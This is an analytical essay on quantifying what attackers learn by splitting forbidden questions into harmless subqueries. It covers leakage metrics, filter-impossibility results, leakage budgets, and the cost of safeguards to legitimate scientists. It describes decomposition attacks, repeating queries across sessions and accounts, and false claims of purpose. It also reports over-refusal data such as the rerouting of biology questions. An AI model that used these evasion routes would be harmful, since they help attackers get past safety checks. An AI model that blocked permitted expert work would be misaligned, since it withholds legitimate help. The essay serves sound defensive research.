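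Researchers who study leakage from computer programs met this puzzle long before. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argued that the drop in an attacker's uncertainty can't measure a leak if the attacker may have started with false assumptions. They measured the accuracy of the attacker's beliefs instead. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) gives their formula as the logarithm of p_after over p_before for the true secret, which is pointwise mutual information again. The 2012 paper discusses a case in which the measured leak is larger than the secret itself. Clarkson and colleagues' explanation was that correcting a wrong belief takes more information than filling in a missing one.

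That is reasonable, but it makes an average over 35 questions harder to interpret. A few questions that the attacking model happened to get badly wrong can contribute a large share of the total, and another attacker might not have made those mistakes.

### A positive score without any information

An average IIL above zero doesn't prove that the replies were informative. Suppose the replies are useless and only shift the attacking model's beliefs at random. On half the questions, its belief in the right answer rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and on the other half it falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Its average belief is unchanged, but the IIL scores are 0.26 and −0.08, which average 0.09. The average is positive because a rise in belief adds more to the score than an equal fall subtracts.

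In the extreme case, the attacker reads something irrelevant and becomes certain of a randomly chosen option. The attacker scores 1.39 when that option is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.35 nats, although the attacker is no better at answering than before. Three of the eight IIL figures in the table, all for PAIR, are below this average. Subtracting the probabilities would give an average of zero in both examples.

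The leakage in the experiment may still have been real. Noise of this sort would probably raise the scores of both attacks, so it doesn't explain the difference between them well. But it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret without a control. The obvious control is to let the weak model answer its own subqueries, as Brown and colleagues did, and subtract the resulting score. Glukhov and colleagues compared each attacker only with its own belief before the attack.

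For the larger experiment, they also reported how often an attacker that was wrong at first was right afterwards. This measure doesn't depend on confidence, and decomposition again beat PAIR. But it has a similar weakness, because with four options, an attacker that abandoned its wrong answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time.

A control would also help interpret the result for one of the four targets, which had been through *unlearning*, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Its own accuracy had fallen from 81.9% to 44.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 56.2% to 29.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Glukhov and colleagues found that decomposition still maintained its performance against this model.

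One explanation is that unlearning removed the answers but left the ordinary facts from which an attacker can infer them. That would be an important weakness in unlearning. Another explanation is that part of the gain came from the attacking model working through the question in steps, rather than from the target's answers. Both may be true, and the published comparison can't show how much each contributed.

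### Are a model's probabilities beliefs?

The attacker's "belief" in these experiments is the probability that the attacking model gives to an answer option as the next piece of text. Researchers can read this number directly, which they can't do with a person. But for a probability of 0.7 to be a meaningful measure of belief, answers given that probability should be right about 70% of the time. A model's probabilities may not meet this standard, and they can also change with the wording or length of the prompt.

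Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, studied how much a model's replies reveal about a number it has been told to keep secret. They report a case where an attack's confidence did not match its accuracy. One of their measures is *channel entropy*, the uncertainty about the secret that remains in the attack's predicted probabilities. For a two-digit number, channel entropy starts at 6.64 bits, and a fully confident and correct attack would bring it to 0.

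The best attack against Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every two-digit number in the test exactly. But the lowest channel entropy that any version of the attack reached was 2.06 bits, which corresponds to giving the correct digit a probability of only about one half. A score based on those probabilities would have seriously understated the leak, because the attacker's best guess was always right.

The error can also go the other way if a model is overconfident. A tester could check by grouping the attacking model's answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. This check takes more than 35 questions, but they needn't be hazardous.

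### What a correct guess is worth

IIL does not account for what an attacker wants to use the knowledge for. *Quantitative information flow*, the study of how much a system's output reveals about a secret, has a measure that does, called *g-leakage*. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (2012). The g is a *gain function*, where g(w, x) is the value to the attacker of taking action w when the secret is x.

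An attacker with beliefs p will choose the action with the highest expected gain, so the attacker's prospects are

V(p) = max over w of Σ p(x) × g(w, x),

where the sum runs over the possible secrets x. The g-leakage is V after the replies minus V before them. Some researchers divide instead of subtracting.

Suppose three people read the replies about leases, permits and jobs. The first enters an office sweepstake with one guess, worth 1 if it is right. The second gets two guesses. The third is a journalist, who gains 1 from a correct story, loses 3 from a false one and can also print nothing, so the journalist should print only when at least 75% sure.

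| Replies read | Belief in Cork | Leakage, one guess | Leakage, two guesses | Leakage, journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |

All three people have the same beliefs at each stage, so their IIL is the same. But the person with two guesses has no use for the third reply, and the journalist has no use for the first two without the third. A firm could safely release any two of the lists if it only wanted to keep the story out of the papers, but not if it wanted a fair sweepstake.

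The same approach can distinguish knowing an answer from being able to act on it. Suppose someone learns the right answer to a technical question but has no laboratory, materials or training. The answer doesn't make any action open to them more valuable, so the g-leakage is zero however high the IIL. Most of the harm from leaking a secret like the new office comes from someone knowing it, but a correct answer is at most one of many things a person would need to make a weapon.

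WMDP is even further from real harm. Glukhov and colleagues note that experts did not consider its questions and answers explicitly dangerous. The 0.95 for biology is evidence that knowledge passed from one model to another through permitted questions, but not that anybody could have used that knowledge to hurt people.

The drawback of g-leakage is that somebody has to choose the gains. This is easy for a sweepstake, but a chatbot provider doesn't know who its attackers are, what they can do or how much they fear being caught, and different guesses would give different scores for the same replies. IIL requires less guesswork, so it may be the better choice for comparing two models.

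Measuring a single run, such as one attacker's conversation, causes a further problem, because g-leakage can be negative even when the questioner has learned something. Suppose gossip has made the employee 7/8 sure of Antwerp, with 1/16 each for Cork and Dresden, and a reply then rules out Antwerp. The employee now gives Cork and Dresden 1/2 each. The chance that the best guess is right has fallen from 7/8 to 1/2, so the g-leakage is −3/8.

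Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, start from a case with these probabilities. They argue that the usual definition uses the attacker's belief both to choose an action and to judge how good it was. They instead judge the old choice by the new knowledge. The employee would have guessed Antwerp, which now has no chance of being right, so the leakage is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2.

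If we measure uncertainty instead of the chance of a correct guess, their corrected leakage equals the sum given earlier for mutual information, which runs over all answers. In this example the sum is 3 bits, half from Cork and half from Dresden. IIL is the forbidden answer's share of the sum, which is 1.5 bits if the secret is Cork.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to estimate how many queries an attack needs. If each reply carries I bits about the attacker's target, they argue that reducing the chance of failure to ε takes at least

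log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. At a tenth of a bit per reply and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 66. In their experiments on seven models, attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker received only the text of the answers, and a few dozen when the attacker could also read the model's full reasoning.

The formula can't be a strict minimum in every case. One truthful yes-or-no answer reveals a yes-or-no secret, but the formula would require ten such answers for a failure rate of one in a thousand. It seems to suit noisy signals better. The formula also measures something different from IIL. The targets included whether a jailbreak would succeed and what a model's hidden instructions were, rather than a conclusion drawn from permitted answers.

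Work on privacy has come closer to the idea of an inferential adversary. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that write messages for a user and know private facts about that user. For instance, an assistant booking a hotel might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The message never mentions diabetes, but the recipient could guess that the user has it.

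For each message, Huang and colleagues gave another language model only the incoming request and the assistant's reply, and had it make three guesses about the user. They then repeated the test with the private facts removed from the assistant's memory and subtracted the new rate of correct guesses from the original rate. This control serves as a starting belief and, unlike IIL, corrects for lucky guesses.

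They told the assistants to protect the user's privacy and collected five replies to each request. The direct column in the table counts cases where at least one reply stated the private fact. The inferred column counts cases where the other model guessed it from at least one reply, after the subtraction.

| Assistant | Named directly | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
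| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The first two assistants would have passed a test for forbidden words with no faults. The recipients in this study weren't attackers and didn't choose their questions, and each guess used only one reply. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) uses "inference" only for this situation and "composition" for disclosures that emerge only from two or more replies. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) defines composition for several AI agents that each hold part of a private fact, and accounts for what the questioner already knows from elsewhere.

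Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, do without beliefs altogether. Their *compositional safety risk* is the probability that the reassembled output belongs to a forbidden set F:

risk = Pr[C(x₁, …, xₖ) ∈ F],

where the x's are the replies to k subqueries and C is whatever combines them. This brings back the yes-or-no test of the security adversary but applies it to the finished product instead of the model's replies. It suits a harmful program or plan better than IIL does, since nobody has to state a starting belief. But a tester still has to decide what belongs in F, and an attacker who could have produced the same output alone counts as a success.

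Liao and colleagues also proved a link between this risk and how well a model predicts text. Take an ideal model that has learned its training data's patterns perfectly. If Δ is the average amount by which the real model's prediction loss on a whole reply exceeds the ideal model's, their risks differ by at most

√(kΔ / 2).

As models improve, Δ shrinks and the real risk must approach the ideal model's risk, which could be high if the training data contain the scattered pieces of a harmful answer.

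The bound is too loose to predict much at present. With five subqueries, it exceeds 1 once Δ is above 0.4 nats, and so excludes nothing. A model that falls short of the ideal by a hundredth of a nat per token would reach a Δ of 3 nats over a 300-token reply.

Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They split 600 harmful goals into five subqueries each and changed only the model that answered them. The same model split the goals and combined the replies every time. Four language-model judges then compared the outputs in pairs. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models' answers tended to produce more useful results.

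GPT-5.2 did well in these comparisons although it partly refused 19% of the subqueries, more than any other model. Liao and colleagues conclude that a partial refusal can still contain enough for an attacker to use. The pairwise judgements rank the models, but they don't measure how much each model added to what the combining model could have written alone.

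## Limiting leakage, and what it costs ordinary users

Once leakage can be measured, a provider could in principle limit it, much as the designer of a differentially private database limits privacy loss. Glukhov and colleagues proposed such a limit for language models in 2024. A year earlier, they had argued that the usual safeguard, a filter that blocks harmful text, can't guarantee safety.

### What a filter cannot guarantee

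The 2023 argument's claims about what a filter can compute rest on different assumptions from its claim about how harmless pieces combine.

Models write code, and a provider may want to block any program that would do harm when run. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general method can read any program and always decide correctly whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly cover real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A provider could still use a filter that blocks every program it can't prove harmless, but this would block a great many useful programs along with all the harmful ones.

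Glukhov and colleagues add an argument that applies to replies of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its reply in any reversible code the user chooses, and the provider considers a coded secret as harmful as a plain one. Any innocent sentence might then mean "Cork" to the person who receives it. A filter that reads only the reply can't rule this out, so it has to permit everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model carries out such instructions without mistakes and that the filter ignores the prompt, where the instructions would appear. Glukhov and colleagues say the result doesn't extend to mechanisms that read both the prompt and the reply.

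The earlier claim about mosaic prompting, or combining pieces, assumes instead that the attacker can ask in separate sessions, that the filter permits each piece, and that the attacker knows how to join them. Even a filter with unlimited computing power would pass the questions about leases, permits and jobs.

The 2023 paper describes one defense in which a provider would accept only prompts built from approved templates and check every possible combination of replies in advance. This would turn the model into a large lookup table, and there could be far too many combinations to check.

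Later research has mostly strengthened the claims about computation. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to open the puzzle and read the request inside, but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues concede that these models may behave in contrived ways, and the proof doesn't show whether any chatbot in use is one of them.

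Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters on existing models. As they gave the filters more computation, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harmful outputs by keywords. A keyword test that sometimes flags harmless text would keep the measured rate above zero even if the filters had removed every harmful output.

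Both papers concern harm that is present in a single prompt or reply, which isn't the difficulty with a decomposition attack.

### A limit for the worst case

The limit that Glukhov and colleagues proposed in 2024 therefore applies to what the attacker learns from all the replies. They call it *information censorship*. A mechanism that controls a model's replies satisfies it if

E[IIL(p; q₁, …, qₖ)] ≤ ε

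for every starting belief p in a stated set and every choice of k questions q₁, …, qₖ. IIL is the leakage score from the previous section, E means the average over the replies that might come back, and ε is the limit.

Suppose the list of leases always includes the other three cities, but includes Bergen only if the new office will be there. An employee who considers all four cities equally likely has a 3/4 chance of seeing a list without Bergen. That list would raise the employee's probability for Cork from 1/4 to 1/3 and leak 0.096 nats. If Bergen is on the list, the office will be there, and the leakage about Cork is zero. The average leakage is 0.072 nats.

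If the list of job advertisements works the same way for Dresden, an employee who has already narrowed the choice to Cork and Dresden would learn from it which city is right. Half the time the list confirms Cork and leaks 0.69 nats, so the average leak is 0.35 nats. A limit of 0.1 nats would let the assistant answer the employee who started with four cities but not the one who started with two. The provider must therefore decide which starting beliefs to protect against. A wider set gives more protection but makes the limit harder to meet.

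### Adding up separate sessions

If an attacker opens a new session for each question, the mechanism can't take earlier answers into account. Glukhov and colleagues therefore looked for a limit on single answers that would also limit the total. If each answer leaks at most ε, their theorem puts the leakage from k answers at no more than

kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ,

where Dⱼ measures how closely answer j depends on the answers before it, for somebody who already knows the secret.

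The D terms are there because two answers can reveal more together than separately. Suppose the firm's plans call the new office "site 3", and another document lists which number stands for which city. If the firm assigned the numbers at random, neither document alone reveals anything about the location, but together they reveal it completely. Someone who already knows that the office will be in Cork can infer from "site 3" that the list pairs 3 with Cork, so the answers depend on each other and D is large.

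D is zero if the secret completely determines every answer, or if the answers are independent for somebody who knows the secret. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that leakage is then additive, so ten answers that each leak at most 0.05 nats would leak at most 0.5 nats in total.

The proof has a gap, however, and the bound can fail. If the list of permits works like the other two, but for Antwerp, the secret city determines all three lists, so D is zero. Each list leaks 0.072 nats on average, and the theorem limits the total to 0.216. But the three lists together always identify the city. In the one case in four where it is Cork, they leak ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the average is 0.35, above the limit. The gap is in the last step of the proof, which sums over all possible answers, although the leakage score counts only the forbidden ones. The version Glukhov and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025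 contains the same step.

The bound does hold for ordinary mutual information, which counts every answer. By that measure each list leaks 0.56 nats and the three together leak 1.39, less than the sum of 1.69. Counting every city also suits the firm better, because it wants to hide the location wherever it is. If the measure counted only one forbidden city, Cork, out of 100 equally likely ones, an assistant could name the right city every time and leak just 0.046 nats on average. But counting every answer means a provider would also have to limit what people learn about answers it doesn't mind them knowing.

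The theorem also covers only questions the attacker chose beforehand, while the researchers' own attacking model adapts its later questions to earlier replies. If no answer depends on another, a provider could solve both problems by making the limit on each answer hold for every belief the attacker might reach. But it would then have to protect against the employee who has narrowed the possibilities to two cities, even if every employee started with four.

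### Returning a blank instead of an answer

To show that a mechanism can meet such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapted *randomised response*, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The mechanism returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise something uninformative, such as a blank. The probability is

t = ε / L,

or 1 if that is smaller, where L is the average leakage from the worst possible question. (The paper sometimes calls this probability q, which is also its letter for a question.) The blanks come up at random, whatever the secret is, so a blank reveals nothing. That avoids the problem of the database auditor whose refusals gave salaries away.

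Suppose a provider allows 0.5 nats of leakage over ten questions, which is 0.05 per question if leakage adds up. If the worst question leaks 1 nat on average, then t is 0.05 / 1, or 5%, and the mechanism withholds 95% of the answers. A user who asks ten questions would get an average of 0.5 real answers.

Allowing more questions doesn't get the user more real answers. With 1,000 questions under the same total limit, each may leak only 0.0005 nats, so t falls to 0.05% and the user again gets 0.5 real answers on average. As long as the mechanism has to withhold anything, the expected number of real answers is the total limit divided by L.

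An attacker who asks ten questions still has a 40% chance of getting at least one real answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and that answer is complete. The limit applies to the average attacker, so it is poor protection against a harm that a single successful attacker could cause.

The share of questions the office assistant can answer depends heavily on what counts as leakage. With a limit of 0.05 nats per question and an employee who initially considers four cities equally likely, the assistant could answer about 70% of questions about leases if only Cork counted as forbidden. If every city counted, as it must for the addition to be valid, the assistant could answer 9%. The manager refitting the Bergen office would get blanks at the same rate as the employee.

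### What the utility theorems prove

Glukhov and colleagues proved two results about how much ordinary users lose when leakage is limited. One is that randomised response alone reduces the average usefulness of the model's replies to t times what it was, if blanks are worthless, so users lose 95% of the benefit at t = 5%.

This is correct but depends on treating every question like the worst one. A provider could use a separate probability for each question, based on how much that question could leak. The assistant would then always answer questions about the canteen menu and withhold answers only to questions that could narrow down the city. This would satisfy the same limit while withholding far fewer answers, so the 95% is a result of using a very simple mechanism. But the provider would have to estimate the leakage from every question, and people with legitimate reasons to ask about leases,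 permits and jobs would still have answers withheld.

The other theorem covers every mechanism that keeps the leakage from a single answer within the limit. It assumes that an honest user also wants information, and it caps how much the user can learn from a reply. The cap is the sum of the leakage limit, the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for somebody who knew the secret, and the information the reply gives about permitted answers to the attacker's question. If there are several forbidden questions or possible attackers, the lowest cap applies.

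Suppose an employee wants to know which of eight equally likely dishes the canteen will serve. Knowing the location of the new office wouldn't help at all, so the cap is at least ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which is enough for a full answer. But if a removal company needs to know the city, and every city counts as forbidden, the cap equals the leakage limit. With a limit of 0.05 nats, the company can learn less than 4% of the 1.39 nats it needs.

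Limiting leakage therefore makes answers less useful to people whose questions overlap with forbidden ones. The theorem doesn't give the number of such people, and it sets only an upper limit on how useful the answers can be, so a particular mechanism may serve them worse than that limit allows.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably sacrifice usefulness for benign users. Their theorems support this for defences that guarantee a limit on what any attacker in the stated set can infer. A provider may reasonably choose a defence without that guarantee. Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, don't guarantee such a limit, but they make many jailbreaks fail and rarely block a harmless query. The theorems don't apply to such a defence, so they can't show that it must fail or that it must make the model much less useful to benign users.

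The guarantee also assumes that the mechanism can't distinguish between users. If the firm can verify that the manager is working on the Bergen office, it can give the manager full answers and still withhold them from everyone else. Glukhov and colleagues had recommended such measures in 2023, including access controls that treat some users as trustworthy.

### Why a chatbot provider can't calculate the limit

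To set t, a provider has to know L, the leakage from the worst possible question. For the office assistant, someone could calculate L from the firm's records and the four cities. For a general chatbot, calculating L would require searching through every possible question and every starting belief in the set, using a list of all the forbidden answers, which nobody has.

Testing can't replace the search. If testers find a question that leaks 0.3 nats, they know the worst question leaks at least that much, but another question might leak ten times as much. In that case, a provider that relied on the tests would set t ten times too high.

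Checking sets of questions directly would avoid the difficulties with adding up, but it is even less practical. Even if users could choose from only 1,000 questions, they could form about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten. Glukhov and colleagues give this growth in the number of sets as their reason for working with single answers.

Even if a provider found the right value, the limit would cover only a fixed number of questions per account, and an attacker with 20 accounts would have 20 times as many. With a limit of 0.5 nats per account, the total could reach 10 nats, and the attacker could expect 10 real answers on average instead of 0.5.

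Even one question can exhaust the limit if the attacker repeats it. At t = 5%, someone who asks the same question in 14 separate sessions has a better than even chance of getting a real answer, and after 59 sessions the chance is 95%. To prevent this, the provider could make the random draw once for each question and reuse the result whenever the question is asked again. But the provider would then have to recognise the question in different words and from different accounts, which requires the kind of record-keeping that the session bound was meant to avoid.

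### Leakage budgets in use

No AI provider appears to have deployed a leakage budget for hazardous knowledge. Researchers have built or designed budgets that let people use a powerful model in the cloud without showing it their private files. Protecting private files is easier because the user's own software holds the secrets and can keep count of what leaves.

The system in *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) records, in nats, how much each answer could reveal to the cloud model. In one configuration, the median was 10 nats per answer. With a cap of 16 nats, the system kept most of its benefit on a question-answering test. But 16 nats are enough to identify one possibility among nearly nine million. A six-digit code has only a million possibilities, so the cap can't rule out an answer disclosing the whole code. *Answer-Only Disclosure* acknowledges that the cap is too loose for a short secret.

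A short secret is also a problem for the design in *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents. An agent that has read private records may reply only by choosing from a menu that another agent wrote without seeing the records. However much the agent has read, a choice among N options reveals at most log₂ N bits, so a menu of 256 options reveals at most 8 bits. But the firm's secret is which of four cities it chose, and 2 bits are enough to reveal that.

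Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, gave a cloud model an abstract description of a user's files and had it plan tasks from that. Software on the user's side limits how much the model learns about each file or other object over the whole conversation. In tests on 60 tasks, the full system lost less than 2.2% of its usefulness. This loss is small, but they measure total exposure by the single object that the model has learned most about. The lists of leases, permits and jobs could each stay within their limits and still reveal Cork when combined. Yu and colleagues don't claim to eliminate inferences from how objects relate to one another.

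### Reducing leakage without a guarantee

Some ways of reducing leakage barely affect ordinary users. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attacks needed only about a tenth as many queries when the attacker could see both the text of the answers and the scores the model gives to possible next words, rather than the text alone. Most people who use a chatbot never see these scores, so a provider can withhold them without inconveniencing many users. Withholding them does little against an attacker who needs only the text.

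Glukhov and colleagues suggest that unlearning might one day provide a guaranteed limit on leakage, but at present it can also make a model less accurate on other subjects. They trained a model to forget material on biology and cybersecurity, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 76.0%. Its accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, although it had not been trained to forget chemistry. They lacked the resources to search for better settings, so a more careful attempt might do less damage. As the previous section described, decomposition attacks still worked on this model.

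Training can also reduce leakage with no obvious loss of usefulness. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studied research agents that read a company's private documents and search the public web. Each search may look harmless, but someone who sees all of them can piece together what the documents contain. Training an agent only to do its task well made the leakage worse, and instructing agents to be careful had inconsistent effects. Training that also penalised revealing searches made the agent leak much less with no loss of task performance, though it doesn't guarantee that nothing will leak. The agent had evidently been revealing more than its task required, which is easier to fix than leakage where the useful answer is itself what the attacker wants.

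*SNEAK* (2026) tested a similar skill in a game where a model has to write a message that lets an ally identify a secret word without helping an opponent guess it. The models that helped their allies most also tended to help the opponent. Human players were about as useful to their allies but leaked much less, so at least some of the trade-off in current models comes from how they choose their words, and better training might reduce it.

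## When legitimate researchers ask the same questions

Most people who ask the kinds of questions found in a decomposition attack have ordinary reasons. A student preparing for an exam, a vaccine researcher or an attacker might ask how laboratories grow viruses. A website's developer, a security tester hired by the owner or a thief might ask how the site checks passwords. The wording can be identical, as with the employee and the manager who both asked about building permits.

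In biology, legitimate researchers and attackers can do the same work as well as ask the same questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Brown and colleagues compared a small Llama model's internal representations of different prompts. Most jailbreak prompts were close to questions that frontier models refuse, while most subqueries were close to WMDP questions, which frontier models answer. The more subqueries an attack used, the more harmless they looked. But WMDP covers hazardous subjects, so the subqueries resembled specialist science questions more than everyday ones. A filter strict enough to catch them would therefore mostly affect specialists.

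### Why most flagged users are innocent

Suppose a provider has ten million users, of whom one in 100,000 is malicious. Even a detector that flags 90% of the malicious users and only 1% of the others would flag 90 malicious users and 99,999 innocent ones, so about 0.09% of the flagged users would be malicious.

A second check with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table shows the number of users flagged by every check so far.

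| Stage | Malicious users | Other users | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After one check | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| After two independent checks | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| After three independent checks | 73 | 10 | 88% |

The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (TPR / FPR),

where TPR and FPR are now the shares of malicious users and of other users that the check flags. Here each check multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The provider pays for this with missed attackers, since each check also clears a tenth of the malicious users who reach it.

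Independence is hard to achieve because two classifiers that read the same question tend to make the same mistakes. A virologist's question, for example, looks suspicious to both. If the second classifier also flagged half of the innocent users flagged by the first, about 50,000 would remain alongside the 81 malicious users, who would make up only 0.16% of the total. A useful second check needs different information, such as where the person works or whether they have permission to test a system.

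Nobody knows the real share of malicious users, and it surely varies by subject. But unless it is much higher than one in 100,000, a single flag is a poor reason to ban someone, though it may justify a milder response, such as a less detailed answer.

Even people who investigate a flag may not be able to tell whether the user is a legitimate researcher. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a Tom's Guide article relaying a New York Times report, describes several users whom Anthropic cut off because their activity looked close to weapons research. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen.

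### What false refusals cost

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. A classifier sent them to a less capable model, which usually answered instead. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers quickly objected to this rerouting, which also applied to chemistry and cybersecurity.

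In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related reroutings in its tests. The classifier now lets through many questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. This suggests that most of the earlier reroutings were unnecessary, at least by Anthropic's later standard. But the 85% is a relative figure, and we can't calculate a false-positive rate without knowing how many questions the classifier still reroutes and how many of those are harmless.

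The update did little to help professional biologists. Fable 5 kept sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published later that month, offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted places but still limited biologists and chemists to the Opus models.

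A classifier with a low overall false-positive rate can still block a large share of one profession's harmless questions. Anthropic's next-generation constitutional classifiers have a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which would produce 5,000 mistakes in ten million harmless queries. If virologists sent 10,000 of those queries and all the mistakes fell on them, the classifier would block half of their questions. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but a provider could show how the mistakes are distributed by publishing false-positive rates by profession or subject.

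In security, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) concedes that the company's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security tasks, such as developing a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, access for verified defenders | 2.0% |
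| GPT-5.5-Cyber, restricted access | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, restricted access | 95.0% |

These figures show how much an authorised tester's results depend on the type of access. The verified defenders' version removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it completed hardly any more of the requests. The model's own training must have caused nearly all the refusals, so a tester who needed this kind of help would have had to obtain a different model. The figures are not false-refusal rates, because OpenAI chose high-risk requests that it would not want a general model to complete for strangers.

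Individual accounts show that the delay can be short. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved for wider access three hours later. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* describes its author's wait of a few days. Both people got access, so their experience may not resemble that of people whom Anthropic rejected or who never applied.

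### The most useful help looked like ordinary science

If false refusals fell only on questions that were useless to attackers, a provider could simply relax its safeguards. The biology results of Russinovich and colleagues, who had a weak model consult frontier models, suggest otherwise. They scored eight steps of a hypothetical attack separately, with 25 answers per step in each condition. Four of the steps show the contrast:

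| Step | Weak model with harness | With GPT-5.5 | With Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory genetics | 75.7 | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 67.1 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| Evading countermeasures | 76.9 | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| Preparing for release | 78.1 | 77.8 | 78.7 |

Consulting a frontier model added 12 to 15 points on the two laboratory steps, which draw on knowledge many scientists use. It added 3 to 5 points on evading countermeasures and almost nothing on preparing for release, where the questions were more likely to reveal the purpose.

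Refusals explain the pattern better than differences in how much room the weak model had to improve. Gains tended to be smaller on steps where GPT-5.5's classifiers blocked many of the consultations. The weak model had less room to improve on some steps than on others, but it started at about the same level on laboratory genetics as on the two steps where help made little difference. With only five prompts per step, though, the choice of prompts may have affected the differences.

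Current safeguards therefore seem to work best on questions that few legitimate users ask. Most of the help attackers can still get comes from answers to questions that biologists also ask, and a provider can't withhold those answers without affecting the biologists.

### Giving less detail

A provider can give a partial answer rather than answering in full or refusing. It can explain a principle but leave out operational details, such as exact quantities or working code. This suits a student who wants to know why a laboratory takes a certain precaution, but it is much less useful to an attacker who needs the procedure.

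But a researcher who already understands the principle may need exactly the details that the answer leaves out. The attacker may also be able to get those details from another source. Liao and colleagues found that partial refusals could still contain enough information to be useful.

Anthropic's rerouting is a variant of this approach. A biologist whose question goes to Opus 5 still gets an answer, but a weaker one than Fable 5 would have given. An attacker gets the weaker answer too, so rerouting protects against misuse only if the fallback model remains far too weak to help with a serious attack. That will be harder to ensure if providers keep upgrading their fallback models.

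### Asking about the purpose

A model can also ask why the user wants to know. In the office example, the manager could explain that they're asking about building permits for the Bergen refit. The assistant could then confirm the permit for Bergen without listing the other cities. The manager would have everything needed for the refit, and the answer wouldn't rule out any city for the new office.

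The weakness is that lying is easy. An employee could get the whole list by claiming, in four separate sessions, to be refitting the office in a different city. The spies who used Claude in 2025 claimed to be doing defensive testing, and Talos found that attackers often got help simply by claiming to own a system.

Suppose 95% of honest users and 90% of attackers can give a plausible purpose. By the rule for combining checks, a plausible answer multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 0.90 / 0.95, lowering them by only about 5%. An implausible answer doubles the odds, but they were already tiny. So unless the provider can verify what the user says, asking about the purpose is more useful for tailoring a response to an honest user than for finding a dishonest one.

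### Verified access for professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their safeguards for users they have verified. OpenAI's security programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The terms below come from OpenAI's guide to Daybreak and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The security terms are those of late 2026.

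| Access | Who can apply | Main requirements | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: age 18 or over, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | Defensive work; the newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorised testing; the newest specialised model needs further approval |
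| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | A paid plan, an identity or business check and a description of the work | Defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing, background checks and strict account security | Authorised testing; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems; up to 25 users |
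| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Verifiable identity and affiliation, and a purpose that fits the institution's mission | Approved research uses |

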